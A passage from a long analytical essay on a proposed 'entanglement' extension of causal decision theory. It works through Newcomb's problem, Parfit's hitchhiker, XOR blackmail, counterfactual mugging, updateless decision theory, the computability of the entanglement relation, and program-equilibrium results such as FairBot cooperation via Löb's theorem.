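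The same threshold applies in Newcomb's problem. Let r now be the probability that the predictor runs the agent's function, and p the probability that the opaque box is full if he doesn't. One-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000). The terms with p cancel, so one-boxing is better by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This agrees with the break-even accuracy of 0.5005, because a predictor who runs the agent's function once in a thousand games and otherwise tosses a coin is right with probability 0.001 + 0.999/2 = 0.5005.

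An agent can't estimate r just by counting how often people's choices match. She needs the probability that her opponent runs the same function, which is harder to find out. Altair thinks that in many cases one can reasonably expect an opponent to choose as one does, but choices can match without a shared function. If two strangers each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other, their choices match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games, although neither would change her choice if the other did.

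Even that probability isn't enough if the players have different beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they are entangled, he thinks there is a 20% chance, and they do run the same function. The function returns "cooperate" given her beliefs, because 3 × 0.5 is greater than 1, but "defect" given his, because 3 × 0.2 is less than 1, so she cooperates and gets nothing.

So r has to be the probability that he is entangled with her and holds beliefs that would lead him to cooperate. To estimate r, she has to think about what he believes about her, including what he thinks she believes about him. Entanglement was meant to free the players from this sort of loop. It does so when they can prove that they are entangled and know that they have the same beliefs, but the loop returns when they are uncertain.

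### Does Parfit's hitchhiker "trivially" fall?

According to the entanglement post, Parfit's hitchhiker "trivially falls" to the reasoning used in Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent's graph includes past events. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The agent is now safely in town and must decide whether to pay.

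Suppose being in town with her money is worth $0, paying is worth −$1,000, and dying is worth −$1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses to pay, because the driver has already rescued her. For a CDT+E agent, assume that the driver decides by running her function on the beliefs she would have in town, and that he never makes a mistake. Her class contains both her choice in town and the driver's run, so the rescue is downstream of something she sets. But she already knows that he rescued her, and the proposal has no rule for how she should use this knowledge.

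She could update on the rescue and then intervene. She first revises her beliefs about the background factors, then sets both nodes and recalculates everything downstream, including the rescue. If she sets the nodes to "pay", the driver takes her to town and she loses $1,000, but if she sets them to "refuse", he leaves her in the desert and she dies, so she pays. This is the order of Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, and presumably what the author has in mind.

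She could also intervene first and then condition on the rescue. Once she has set both nodes to "refuse", the rescue has probability zero. Conditioning on it would require dividing by zero, so refusing has no defined value and she can't compare it with paying. Altair warns of this in a footnote about graphs that contain probabilities of 0 and 1.

If the driver sometimes misreads her, the calculation becomes possible but gives the opposite verdict. Suppose he makes a mistake 1% of the time, whatever her function returns. If she sets both nodes to "refuse", he still rescues her with probability 0.01, so she can condition on the rescue. She is then certain to be in town, where refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth −$1,000. She therefore refuses, as a CDT agent does, and the same holds for any error rate above zero.

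Updating first also becomes more complicated. The rescue is evidence about whether the driver misread her, so let e be her probability, after updating, that he did. If she sets the nodes to "pay", he rescues her only if he didn't make a mistake. If she sets them to "refuse", he rescues her only if he did. The values are

Pay: −$1,000 × (1 − e) − $1,000,000 × e

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × (1 − e)

She pays if e is less than 999/1999, or just under a half. The value of e depends on how likely she had thought she was to pay. If she had thought paying and refusing equally likely, e is 0.01 and she pays. If she had been certain that she would refuse, only a mistake can explain the rescue, so e is 1. She then refuses, because a driver who was misreading her would have left her in the desert if she had been willing to pay. She switches from paying to refusing when her earlier probability of paying falls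 below about 1%, so being almost sure that she will refuse gives her a reason to refuse.

FDT avoids this problem because the agent uses the rescue only to identify which output to set. Paying has an expected value of 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, and refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000, so she pays regardless of what she had expected.

| What she does with her knowledge of the rescue | Driver never errs | Driver errs 1% of the time |
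|---|---|---|
| Updates on it, then intervenes and recalculates | Pay | Pay, unless she was almost sure she would refuse |
| Intervenes, then conditions on it | No verdict | Refuse |
| Uses it only to choose which output to set | Pay | Pay |

CDT doesn't need a rule here about whether to update before or after intervening. A CDT agent sets only her act in town, which doesn't affect the rescue, so she gets the same answer either way. The order matters under the joint intervention because one of the nodes she sets affects an event she remembers.

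She is then in much the same position as someone who knows in advance what her choice will lead to. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT, and that some of the supposed problems belong instead to our theories of subjunctive supposition, which are theories about what would be the case if something were so. The hitchhiker case fits this diagnosis well, because the formula for CDT+E requires the agent to suppose that her function returns "refuse" but doesn't specify which of the facts she knows she should hold fixed under that supposition.

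The same gap appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger box if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the larger box full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem, with the full box in place of the rescue. For a 99% accurate predictor and an agent who would take both boxes if the larger one were empty, their FDT calculation gives $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Their formula for this case lists the full box among the conditions, but their calculation averages over a full and an empty box. Intervening and then conditioning on the full box would have given $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing.

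### Which order is better?

Another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, XOR blackmail, is a reason not to condition last. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether this is true and works out whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a certain letter. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

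- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

The letter arrives and explains all this. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying won't get rid of any termites, while an EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying proves that she has none.

Suppose the predictor runs the agent's function, and a CDT+E agent intervenes on both nodes before conditioning on the letter. If she sets them to "pay", she concludes that she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she sets them to "refuse", she concludes that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, as an EDT agent does. If she instead conditions on the letter before intervening, the intervention doesn't change her probability of termites and paying can only add to her losses, so she refuses.

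Conditioning last thus gives CDT+E the faults of both older theories. The agent won't pay the driver who would save her life, but she pays a blackmailer whom a CDT agent would ignore. Anyone who likes CDT+E for its verdict in Newcomb's problem should therefore want the agent to update first, or to use her observations as an FDT agent does.

*On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates a drawback of this choice. An FDT agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that it would make her miserable, but she would much rather exist and be miserable than not exist. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she probably wouldn't exist, so she has the child. A CDT agent in her position doesn't have the child and lives a better life.

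A CDT+E agent would reason the same way if she could prove that her father's decision was entangled with hers. Updating first would lead her to have the child. If there was some chance that her father would have had her anyway, conditioning last would let her take her existence as given and decline. So conditioning last leads to the more sensible choice here, though it did badly with the blackmailer. It is also hard to accept the hitchhiker's reason for paying while rejecting this agent's reason for having the child, since both agents would be protecting something they already have.

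*On Functional Decision Theory* also objects that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. The objection applies to a CDT+E agent who updates first. If the driver predicts perfectly, refusing to pay is worth −$1,000,000 only because the agent imagines dying in the desert, where she never gets the chance to refuse. The critique recommends that FDT's defenders describe the theory as evaluating outputs of a function, not acts. That would make the hitchhiker's calculation coherent. But CDT is a theory about the consequences of acts, so a defender of CDT+E who adopts this description gives up part of the claim to be extending CDT.

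### The smoking lesion and ordinary choices

In the smoking lesion problem, CDT+E recommends smoking, as CDT does. Neither the lesion nor the cancer can be in the agent's class, so setting her choice doesn't change her probability of cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares found the smoking lesion problem surprisingly awkward to model. The lesion changes what the agent likes, so the model needs one decision function for an agent who enjoys smoking and another for an agent who doesn't. The two functions return different acts, so they are not entangled. But a CDT+E agent has to begin by finding her own decision node, and this agent doesn't know which of the two functions she is running. The correlation between smoking and the lesion is also hard to explain. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be evidence of a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon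 the problem.

A cleaner example is Yudkowsky's story about chewing gum. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, but the gum itself protects them:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

If nine in ten chewers have the gene and only one in ten non-chewers do, about 81% of chewers die and about 20% of non-chewers do. An EDT agent who relies on these figures avoids gum. CDT and CDT+E agents hold the probability of the gene fixed at some g. For them, chewing lowers the risk of death by 0.10g + 0.03(1 − g), which is between 3 and 10 percentage points, so they chew.

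Yudkowsky also takes a problem from Weiner in which the agent's friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, with rockets in their heels that let them carry out a rescue. Robots always jump in, and humans almost never do. An EDT agent may jump because jumping would be evidence that she has rockets. In CDT+E, whether she is a robot influences her decision function, so it is upstream of the node she sets. She should jump only if she already thinks it likely enough that she is a robot.

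CDT+E also agrees with CDT in most everyday decisions, such as whether to study for an exam. Other students may be entangled with the agent, but this matters only if their choices affect her result, as when the teacher grades on a curve.

Voting is a harder case. Suppose voting costs an agent $10 worth of time, a win for her side is worth $1,000 to her, and her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election. If she follows CDT and cares only about the result, she values her vote at 10 cents and stays at home. If she followed the extended theory and were entangled with 500 other supporters, and their votes together with hers raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, voting would be worth $50 to her and she would go. But she can't inspect the other supporters' decision functions, let alone prove that they match hers, so under the extended theory's rule as stated, she stays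 at home too.

The table compares the four theories' verdicts. The verdicts for games with a predictor or a driver are based on the assumption that he runs the agent's function and the agent knows this. For XOR blackmail, the last column uses FDT's verdict.

| Game | CDT | EDT | CDT+E | TDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Bostrom's variant | No stable choice | One box | One box | One box |
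| Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no entanglement proved | Defect | Depends on the correlation | Defect | Depends on the probability of a shared computation |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the order of updating and intervening | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Depends on the order of updating and intervening | Refuse |
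| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Studying for an exam | Study | Study | Study | Study |

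## Why do its versions disagree about counterfactual mugging?

In counterfactual mugging, a perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, he asks the agent for $100. After heads, he pays her $1,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid him after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he explains all this and asks for the money. The entanglement post says that a CDT+E agent refuses if she uses weak entanglement and pays if she uses strong entanglement. The second verdict doesn't follow from the definition. Her choice depends on whether she lets the result of the toss into her calculation, and a larger entanglement class doesn't change whether she does.

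### Before and after the toss

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

Vladimir Nesov introduced the game in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with a prize of $10,000, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. He notes that an agent who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fines her $1,000 for refusing to pay. A CDT agent would sign it. But she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, and by then, under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money.

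Parfit's hitchhiker at least pays for a rescue that happened, whereas this agent would be paying for a prize she knows she will never get. The order of updating and intervening mattered for the hitchhiker, but this agent refuses in either order because nothing she sets affects the coin.

In 2009 Yudkowsky listed a version of counterfactual mugging with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 among the problems he couldn't solve. He thought the agent should obviously pay, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to pay. But the agent already knows how the coin landed when the predictor asks her to pay, and he had no general theory on which she should decide "as if" she didn't know.

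### What strong entanglement adds

The post's graph has three logical nodes: the agent's choice, the predictor's forecast of that choice, and an imagined agent who receives $1,000 after heads. Under weak entanglement, which compares two particular decisions, the agent's class contains her choice and the forecast. The author says the agent then sees no benefit in paying and refuses. Under strong entanglement, which compares all decisions, the class also contains the imagined agent. The author says every member then computes the same list of acts, in which the real agent and the forecast agent pay and the imagined agent receives the $1,000.

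But receiving money isn't a choice, so adding the recipient to the class gives the agent nothing more to decide. Even if she could turn the money down, she would take it. Whether the predictor offers it depends on his forecast, which was already in the weak class.

To see this in numbers, let t be the agent's probability that the coin landed tails. The formulas for weak and strong CDT+E both give

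Pay: (1 − t) × $1,000 − t × $100

Refuse: $0

She pays if t is less than 10/11. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, t is 1, so paying is worth −$100 and she refuses under both versions. If she used t = 1/2 instead, she would pay under both. One commenter on the post noticed that the imagined recipient seemed to play no role.

The author may have reached the two verdicts by adding up the class members' payoffs, since the slogan about maximising utility "for the equivalence class" allows that reading. The strong class would then gain $800 from paying (−$100 − $100 + $1,000), and the weak class would lose $200. This would explain the disagreement, but it is a bad way to decide. The total includes $100 that the forecast agent never hands over and $1,000 that nobody receives. It also ignores how the coin is weighted. If the chance of heads were only 1%, a policy of paying would lose $89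 on average, but the strong class's total would still be $800.

In the umbrella example, the agent had to set only the nodes of members who share her present beliefs. The same restriction would remove the imagined recipient, who believes that the coin landed heads.

The author concluded from the conflicting verdicts that "our current concept of entanglement between agents and decisions is incomplete". They wanted a relation that would make the agent pay without losing the Prisoner's Dilemma over trivial differences, but had found only non-transitive ones.

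A better entanglement relation probably wouldn't help. Entanglement determines which nodes the agent sets, but the verdict here depends on the probability she assigns to the coin's outcome, which none of those nodes affects. The author came close to this view in the discussion, saying that counterfactual mugging looked like the first game an agent couldn't win just by learning the right causes and correlations.

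### Choosing as if before the toss

The agent pays if she is updateless, meaning that she evaluates her options with the probabilities she had before the observation. She uses the fact that the coin landed tails to identify her decision, which is what to do when the predictor asks for money after tails, but she still gives the heads branch its original weight of 1/2 in her calculation. FDT handles the hitchhiker's rescue in the same way.

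An agent could also arrive at t = 1/2 without ignoring anything she knows. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by simulating her, and tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads. If she can't tell whether she is the simulation and thinks both possibilities equally likely, paying is worth $450 to the real agent, so she pays. The author considered this argument and found it confusing, because it makes the predictor at least partly a liar, when he is supposed to be honest. The argument also works only for some methods of prediction. If he proves a theorem about her program without running it, she has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation.

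### One act, a list of acts or a policy

Updatelessness does not specify what an entanglement class chooses. In the weak version, the class chooses one act for everyone, and in the strong version, it chooses a list with one act for each decision. A game that Wei Dai published in 2010 is a problem for both. A predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows her own number and chooses A or B without contacting the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

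The copies run the same function and face the same decision, so they are weakly entangled. Weak CDT+E sets both nodes to A or both to B, and loses either way. Strong CDT+E also loses, because its formula lets nodes differ only if they face different decisions.

The verdict depends on whether a copy's number is part of what she believes or part of what she is deciding, and the definitions don't specify which. If it is part of her decision, the copies face different decisions. Strong CDT+E could then assign A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. But the copies would be weakly entangled only if the function always returned the same act for both decisions, and a function like that can't win.

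An unrestricted list, with a separate act for every node, would win Wei Dai's game. It would also let an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect while setting her copy to cooperate, which is why the formula had to rule it out. The class needs something that lets its members act differently only when their information differs. A policy, meaning a function from beliefs to acts, does this. The two copies have four policies to choose from:

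| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, so the copies must also break the tie the same way, such as by preferring the policy that gives A to copy 1. If each picked one of the two policies at random, they would act differently only half the time, and each would expect $5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two exact copies with the same beliefs still have to act alike under any policy, so they cooperate.

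Policies work less well when the members of a class have different interests. Ana and Ben, the contributors to a common pot in the earlier example, run the same function. Suppose again that the rate is high and Ben has misread it as low. If Ana chooses a policy using what she knows, she does best with "keep if the rate looks high, contribute if it looks low". Ben then contributes by mistake, and she gets $22 instead of the $18 she would get if everyone contributed. But Ben thinks the rate is low, so he would never choose that policy, and Ana is wrong to assume that he will follow it. They can expect to choose the same policy if they start from the same point, before either has looked at the rate. Wei Dai called his solution straightforward only for agents with the same source code and preferences.

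### How close this comes to updateless decision theory

Wei Dai had already proposed an updateless theory, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program whose input contains all her memories and observations. She considers programs that the world might be, some of which call her own program, and works out how each would run for each output she could return on her input. She then picks the output with the highest expected utility. Her observations never lead her to set a world's probability to zero.

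The post's first example is counterfactual mugging, with Nesov's prize of $10,000 and an agent who starts with $100. If she pays, she has nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she has $100 in both, so she pays.

In everyday decisions, a theory that never updates usually gives the same answers as one that does. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. She wants the highest average score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. What she says after seeing one red ball affects her score only in sequences that begin with red. In those sequences the second ball is red 4/9 of the time, so her best answer is 4/9, the same as if she had updated. The two approaches give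 different answers when her response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she observes something else, as it does when somebody predicts that response.

This first version of UDT chose an output only for the input the agent had received, and Wei Dai designed the game with numbered copies to show the flaw in this. Suppose copy 1 asks what her choice implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and they lose either way. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry they win either way, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. *UDT1.01* (2024) likens the first version to a player who decides as if her move were independent of everyone else's, when she should be teaming up with her alternate selves.

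One reader tried to rescue the first version by having copy 1 believe that A wins and B loses, and copy 2 believe the reverse. The copies then choose differently and win, and their beliefs about the acts they choose turn out to be true. The objection was that this is cheating, because the reader picked those beliefs knowing which answer they had to produce. An agent needs a general way to reason about programs, and it isn't clear that any such method would make either copy certain of its belief.

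Wei Dai's own solution was to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For a policy f, let M(f, E) be the weight the agent gives to history E if she implements f, and U(E) the utility of that history. The policy's expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value before she looks at any input. When she receives input X, she returns f*(X).

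We can bring CDT+E close to this theory by having the agent choose a policy and use her earlier probabilities. If P₀ stands for those probabilities, the rule becomes

Updateless CDT+E: choose the policy f that maximises Σ P₀(o | do(every node in K follows f)) × U(o)

The intervention now replaces the function at each node in the class, instead of setting the node to a fixed act. Both changes are necessary, because each deals with a different game:

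| What the class chooses | Probabilities | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act | After the observation | Refuse | Lose |
| One act | Before the observation | Pay | Lose |
| A policy | After the observation | Refuse | Win |
| A policy | Before the observation | Pay | Win |

The theories still differ in what they count as a consequence of the agent's choice. CDT+E requires a proof that another node always matches hers. In UDT she can also take account of a program that returns only the first bit of her output, or that agrees with her on only some inputs. This requires what Wei Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates the logical consequences of her choice. He left open how to build one. CDT+E also keeps the causal graph and its cuts, so it still recommends smoking in the lesion problem. It is less clear that UDT belongs to the causal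 family. A commenter on *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* thought it much closer to updateless EDT than to updateless CDT.

The updateless version also disagrees with CDT on some action-determined problems where weak CDT+E agrees with it. In these problems, the agent's decision affects her payoff only through her act. Once the coin has landed tails, counterfactual mugging is action-determined from the agent's point of view, since only her $100 is still at stake. Under CDT she should keep it, but under updateless CDT+E she should hand it over.

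### Is it rational to pay?

One commenter on the entanglement post thought that the argument for paying depended entirely on the stipulation that the predictor is honest. The commenter argued that in real life, someone who asks for money because of a bargain you never heard of is probably running a scam, so a decision theory shouldn't be designed around such offers. This is sensible advice about strangers, but it doesn't apply to an agent who is certain that the predictor is honest.

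The author's first intuition was also that paying is "an outright loss of $100 with no real purpose". The author was thinking of Nesov's postscript, which asks readers to assume that the coin was almost certain to land tails and that the offer will never be repeated. After more thought, the author decided that the issue was a kind of virtue. On this view, an agent should respond to a situation in the way that would earn her the most over a history in which she always responds that way. For instance, if she met the predictor often, paying would be profitable as long as more than one coin in eleven landed heads.

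The commenter replied that other people notice virtue and reward it in the agent's actual future, so she doesn't need to consider what might have happened to her instead. The author agreed that future rewards are a reason to make sacrifices and wanted a theory that could include them without predicting when they would arrive. But future rewards can't justify paying in Nesov's game, because he stipulates that paying changes nothing else.

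Readers of Nesov's post argued about whether to pay when the offer is made only once. One defender of paying asked the others to imagine that the coin had landed heads, and that the predictor had said he would have given them $10,000 if they had been willing to pay after tails. They would wish they had been willing, and anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays when asked had better do so. A sceptic answered that the coin had already landed, the game wouldn't be repeated, and paying $100 couldn't improve anyone's chances of anything.

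This resembles the dispute about Newcomb's problem, but the argument from winnings is weaker here. One-boxers leave with more money than two-boxers in the same situation, but here, among people asked for $100, those who refuse are always $100 richer. Payers do better only if we also count the people whose coin landed heads, and the two sides disagree about whether to count them.

Another reader offered a more familiar case. The last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize cost $100 each. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, although the ticket is now worthless. But Bob is a friend whose future goodwill matters, and the story doesn't include the condition that he would have kept a winning ticket if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him.

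A symmetric version of the game removes the bad luck. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $1,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $900 every time, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. Weak CDT+E can get the $900 without updatelessness, so the game is a weaker argument for updatelessness than it looks. If the result of the toss is one of the agent's beliefs, her choices after heads and after tails belong to the same class, and setting both to "pay" gains her the $900 even if she knows how the coin landed. She can't do this in the original game, where she has a choice after only one of the results.

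*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes to keep such recommendations but to base them on something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as a consideration from outside decision theory. This may make paying easier to accept, but it also concedes a good deal to the sceptic, who can say that the agent's reason to pay isn't about the expected results of her choice.

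Another objection concerns a second predictor, who pays $1,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Let p be the probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $450 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $1,000, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Defenders replied that once the agent has met the first predictor, the second is a remote possibility that she can disregard.

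But that reply relies on an observation, and an updateless agent has to specify which observations she sets aside. If she sets aside everything, her choice depends on how likely she once thought it was that she would meet each kind of predictor. If she sets aside only the toss, she needs a reason to treat it differently from her meeting with the predictor. The formula for updateless CDT+E doesn't give her one, because it doesn't specify how far back P₀ goes.

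## Is the entanglement relation well-defined, and can it be computed?

The agent has to find out who belongs to an entanglement class before the class can choose an act or a policy. The definition of weak entanglement determines whether any two functions that always return an act are weakly entangled. However, no program can determine this in every case, and the test proposed in the entanglement post detects a much narrower relation than the one the post defines.

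### Acting alike and having matching texts

Weakly entangled functions always return the same act given the same beliefs, but in the post, the agent tests for this by comparing the functions' texts and showing that their syntax trees "unify". A syntax tree is a diagram of a program's structure, in which each operation branches into the things it applies to. Two trees unify if some replacement of their variables makes them identical. For example, x + 3 and 5 + y unify because replacing x with 5 and y with 3 turns both into 5 + 3.

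Suppose the only belief that matters is a whole number n, such as how many people the agent thinks are watching. One function cooperates if n is even, and another cooperates if n squared is even. They always agree, because n squared is even exactly when n is, so they are weakly entangled. But their trees don't unify, because one has n where the other has n × n, and no substitution for n makes these the same. A person using Coq could prove that the functions are equal with a short argument about odd and even numbers. An agent who only matches trees would miss this and defect against someone who always acts as she does.

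The post lets the agent rename variables but not replace them with other expressions, and this restriction is necessary. Replacing n with 2m turns "cooperate if n is even" into "cooperate if 2m is even", but the second function always cooperates, while the first defects when n is 3. If the agent may only rename variables, functions whose texts match also behave the same way. She may then overlook nodes that are entangled with hers, but she never includes one that isn't.

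### Why no program can decide whether two functions act alike

For any program M, we can define a function that cooperates when the agent believes n, unless M stops within n steps. This function always returns an act, since we can run M for n steps and check whether it has stopped. It behaves the same as a function that always cooperates if and only if M never stops. A general test for equal behaviour would therefore let us determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

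If there are only finitely many possible sets of beliefs, the agent could run both functions on all of them and compare the results. This is impossible in practice, because an agent who keeps track of just 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of beliefs.

A natural compromise is to search for a proof that two functions are equal, which resembles Yudkowsky's idea that computations share a logical node if one can prove them equivalent. This works for the two functions about even numbers, but no sound proof system can prove every pair of equal functions equal. If one could, we could run two searches side by side, one for a set of beliefs on which the functions differ and one for a proof that they never differ. One of the searches would always finish, which would give us the general test that Turing's result rules out.

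People who design programs to play games face the same difficulty. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) wanted their programs to detect when an opponent's output depended on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs compute, implies that no program can decide this in general. Their programs therefore check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. Like matching syntax trees, this replaces a question about behaviour with one that a program can answer.

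### What a length limit does to the classes

A real agent has to stop searching eventually, for example once she has checked every proof of up to 1,000 characters. Her test then always gives an answer, but the relation it detects is no longer transitive. Critch (2016) shows in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if a proof of "if p then q" has x characters and a proof of p has y, we can join them into a proof of q with x + y + c characters, where c is a constant. The joined proof can therefore exceed the agent's limit even when the two original proofs are within it.

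Chains of equalities grow in much the same way. Suppose it takes 600 characters to prove that Ana always acts like Ben, 600 to prove that Ben always acts like Cal, and 50 to join the two proofs. The combined proof that Ana always acts like Cal then has 1,250 characters. Unless there is a shorter proof, Ben's group contains all three people, but Ana's leaves out Cal and Cal's leaves out Ana.

This causes trouble in the game with the common pot. Suppose the rate is low, so every contribution pays each player $4, and all three players now have the same function in different texts. Ben sets all three nodes, so he compares getting $12 if everyone contributes with $10 if nobody does, and he contributes. Ana sets only her own node and Ben's. Two contributions would bring her $8, less than the $10 she could keep, so she keeps her money whatever Cal does. Cal reasons the same way. Ben ends up with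 $4 and the others with $14 each. But Ana has a proof that she and Ben always act alike. If the proof is sound, this outcome is impossible, so the three can't all be following the rule.

The best repair is for each agent to search all the pairs and then join the chains, so that Ana includes Cal because Ben connects them. Joining chains is safe here because each link is a proof of true equality, whereas under the variant definition that lacked transitivity, it put people who act differently in the same class. Still, the classes now depend on who else is in the graph. Without Ben, Ana and Cal would no longer be connected, although neither of them had changed.

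| Relation between two functions | Holds for "n is even" and "n² is even" | A program can always decide it | Forms classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their texts match after renaming variables | No | Yes | Yes |
| A proof of equality exists within a length limit | Yes, if the limit is high enough | Yes, but slowly | No |
| A proof of equality exists | Yes | No | Yes |
| They always act alike | Yes | No | Yes |

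### When the search is part of the function

A CDT+E agent's function includes her search for entangled nodes, so the function's output depends partly on what she finds. It may seem that she must know the result of her search before she can complete it.

Exact copies pose no problem, because every function is entangled with itself, whatever it does internally. So the post's claim to avoid endless loops is correct for functions with matching texts.

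Functions with different texts need another kind of argument. Suppose two programs each search for a proof that they will act alike, using the same proof system and the same length limit. Each cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They are searching for the same proof, so either both find it and cooperate, or neither does and both defect. Either way they act alike, which is the claim to be proved. If this argument fits within the length limit, they find it and cooperate. The circularity is harmless, but the programs have to reason about each other's searches, which they can't do by matching trees.

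The phrase "for every b" causes another problem if the agents have different limits. Suppose Ana checks proofs of up to 1,000 characters and Ben checks proofs of up to 2,000, but they are otherwise the same. Some possible sets of beliefs involve a third player whose entanglement with them takes 1,500 characters to prove. With those beliefs, Ben would include the third player and Ana wouldn't, so they might act differently. If they do, they are not weakly entangled, even in a game with no third player. We can fix this by counting only the beliefs that are possible in the game being played. The relation still forms classes as long as everyone uses the same restricted set.

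### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a similar question under Tennenholtz's term "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and their outputs determine the payoffs. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is now called CliqueBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), each player gets 3. A player who switches to another program gets at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot then defects. Tennenholtz proved a much more general result.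 If a set of independently chosen strategies gives each player at least as much as she could secure when the others try to minimize her payoff, then some program equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs.

To avoid CliqueBot's dependence on identical code, Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a defector.

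It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems that include ordinary arithmetic. Here □S means "the system can prove S". If such a system proves □S → S, meaning "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. So the system can affirm □S → S only for sentences it can already prove, which is surprising because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to affirm it for any sentence.

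Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument is as follows:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Putting these together gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

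The proof uses only the fact that each program acts on a proof about the other, so the programs can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, within limits.

This version of FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a length limit k, and showed that FairBots with a limit cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers two different programs, if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and its limit grows fast enough with the length of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked results of this kind in Lean 4, a proof checker similar to Coq. Some of the outcomes it studies still depend on open questions about the length of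 the shortest proofs.

### What entanglement misses by comparison

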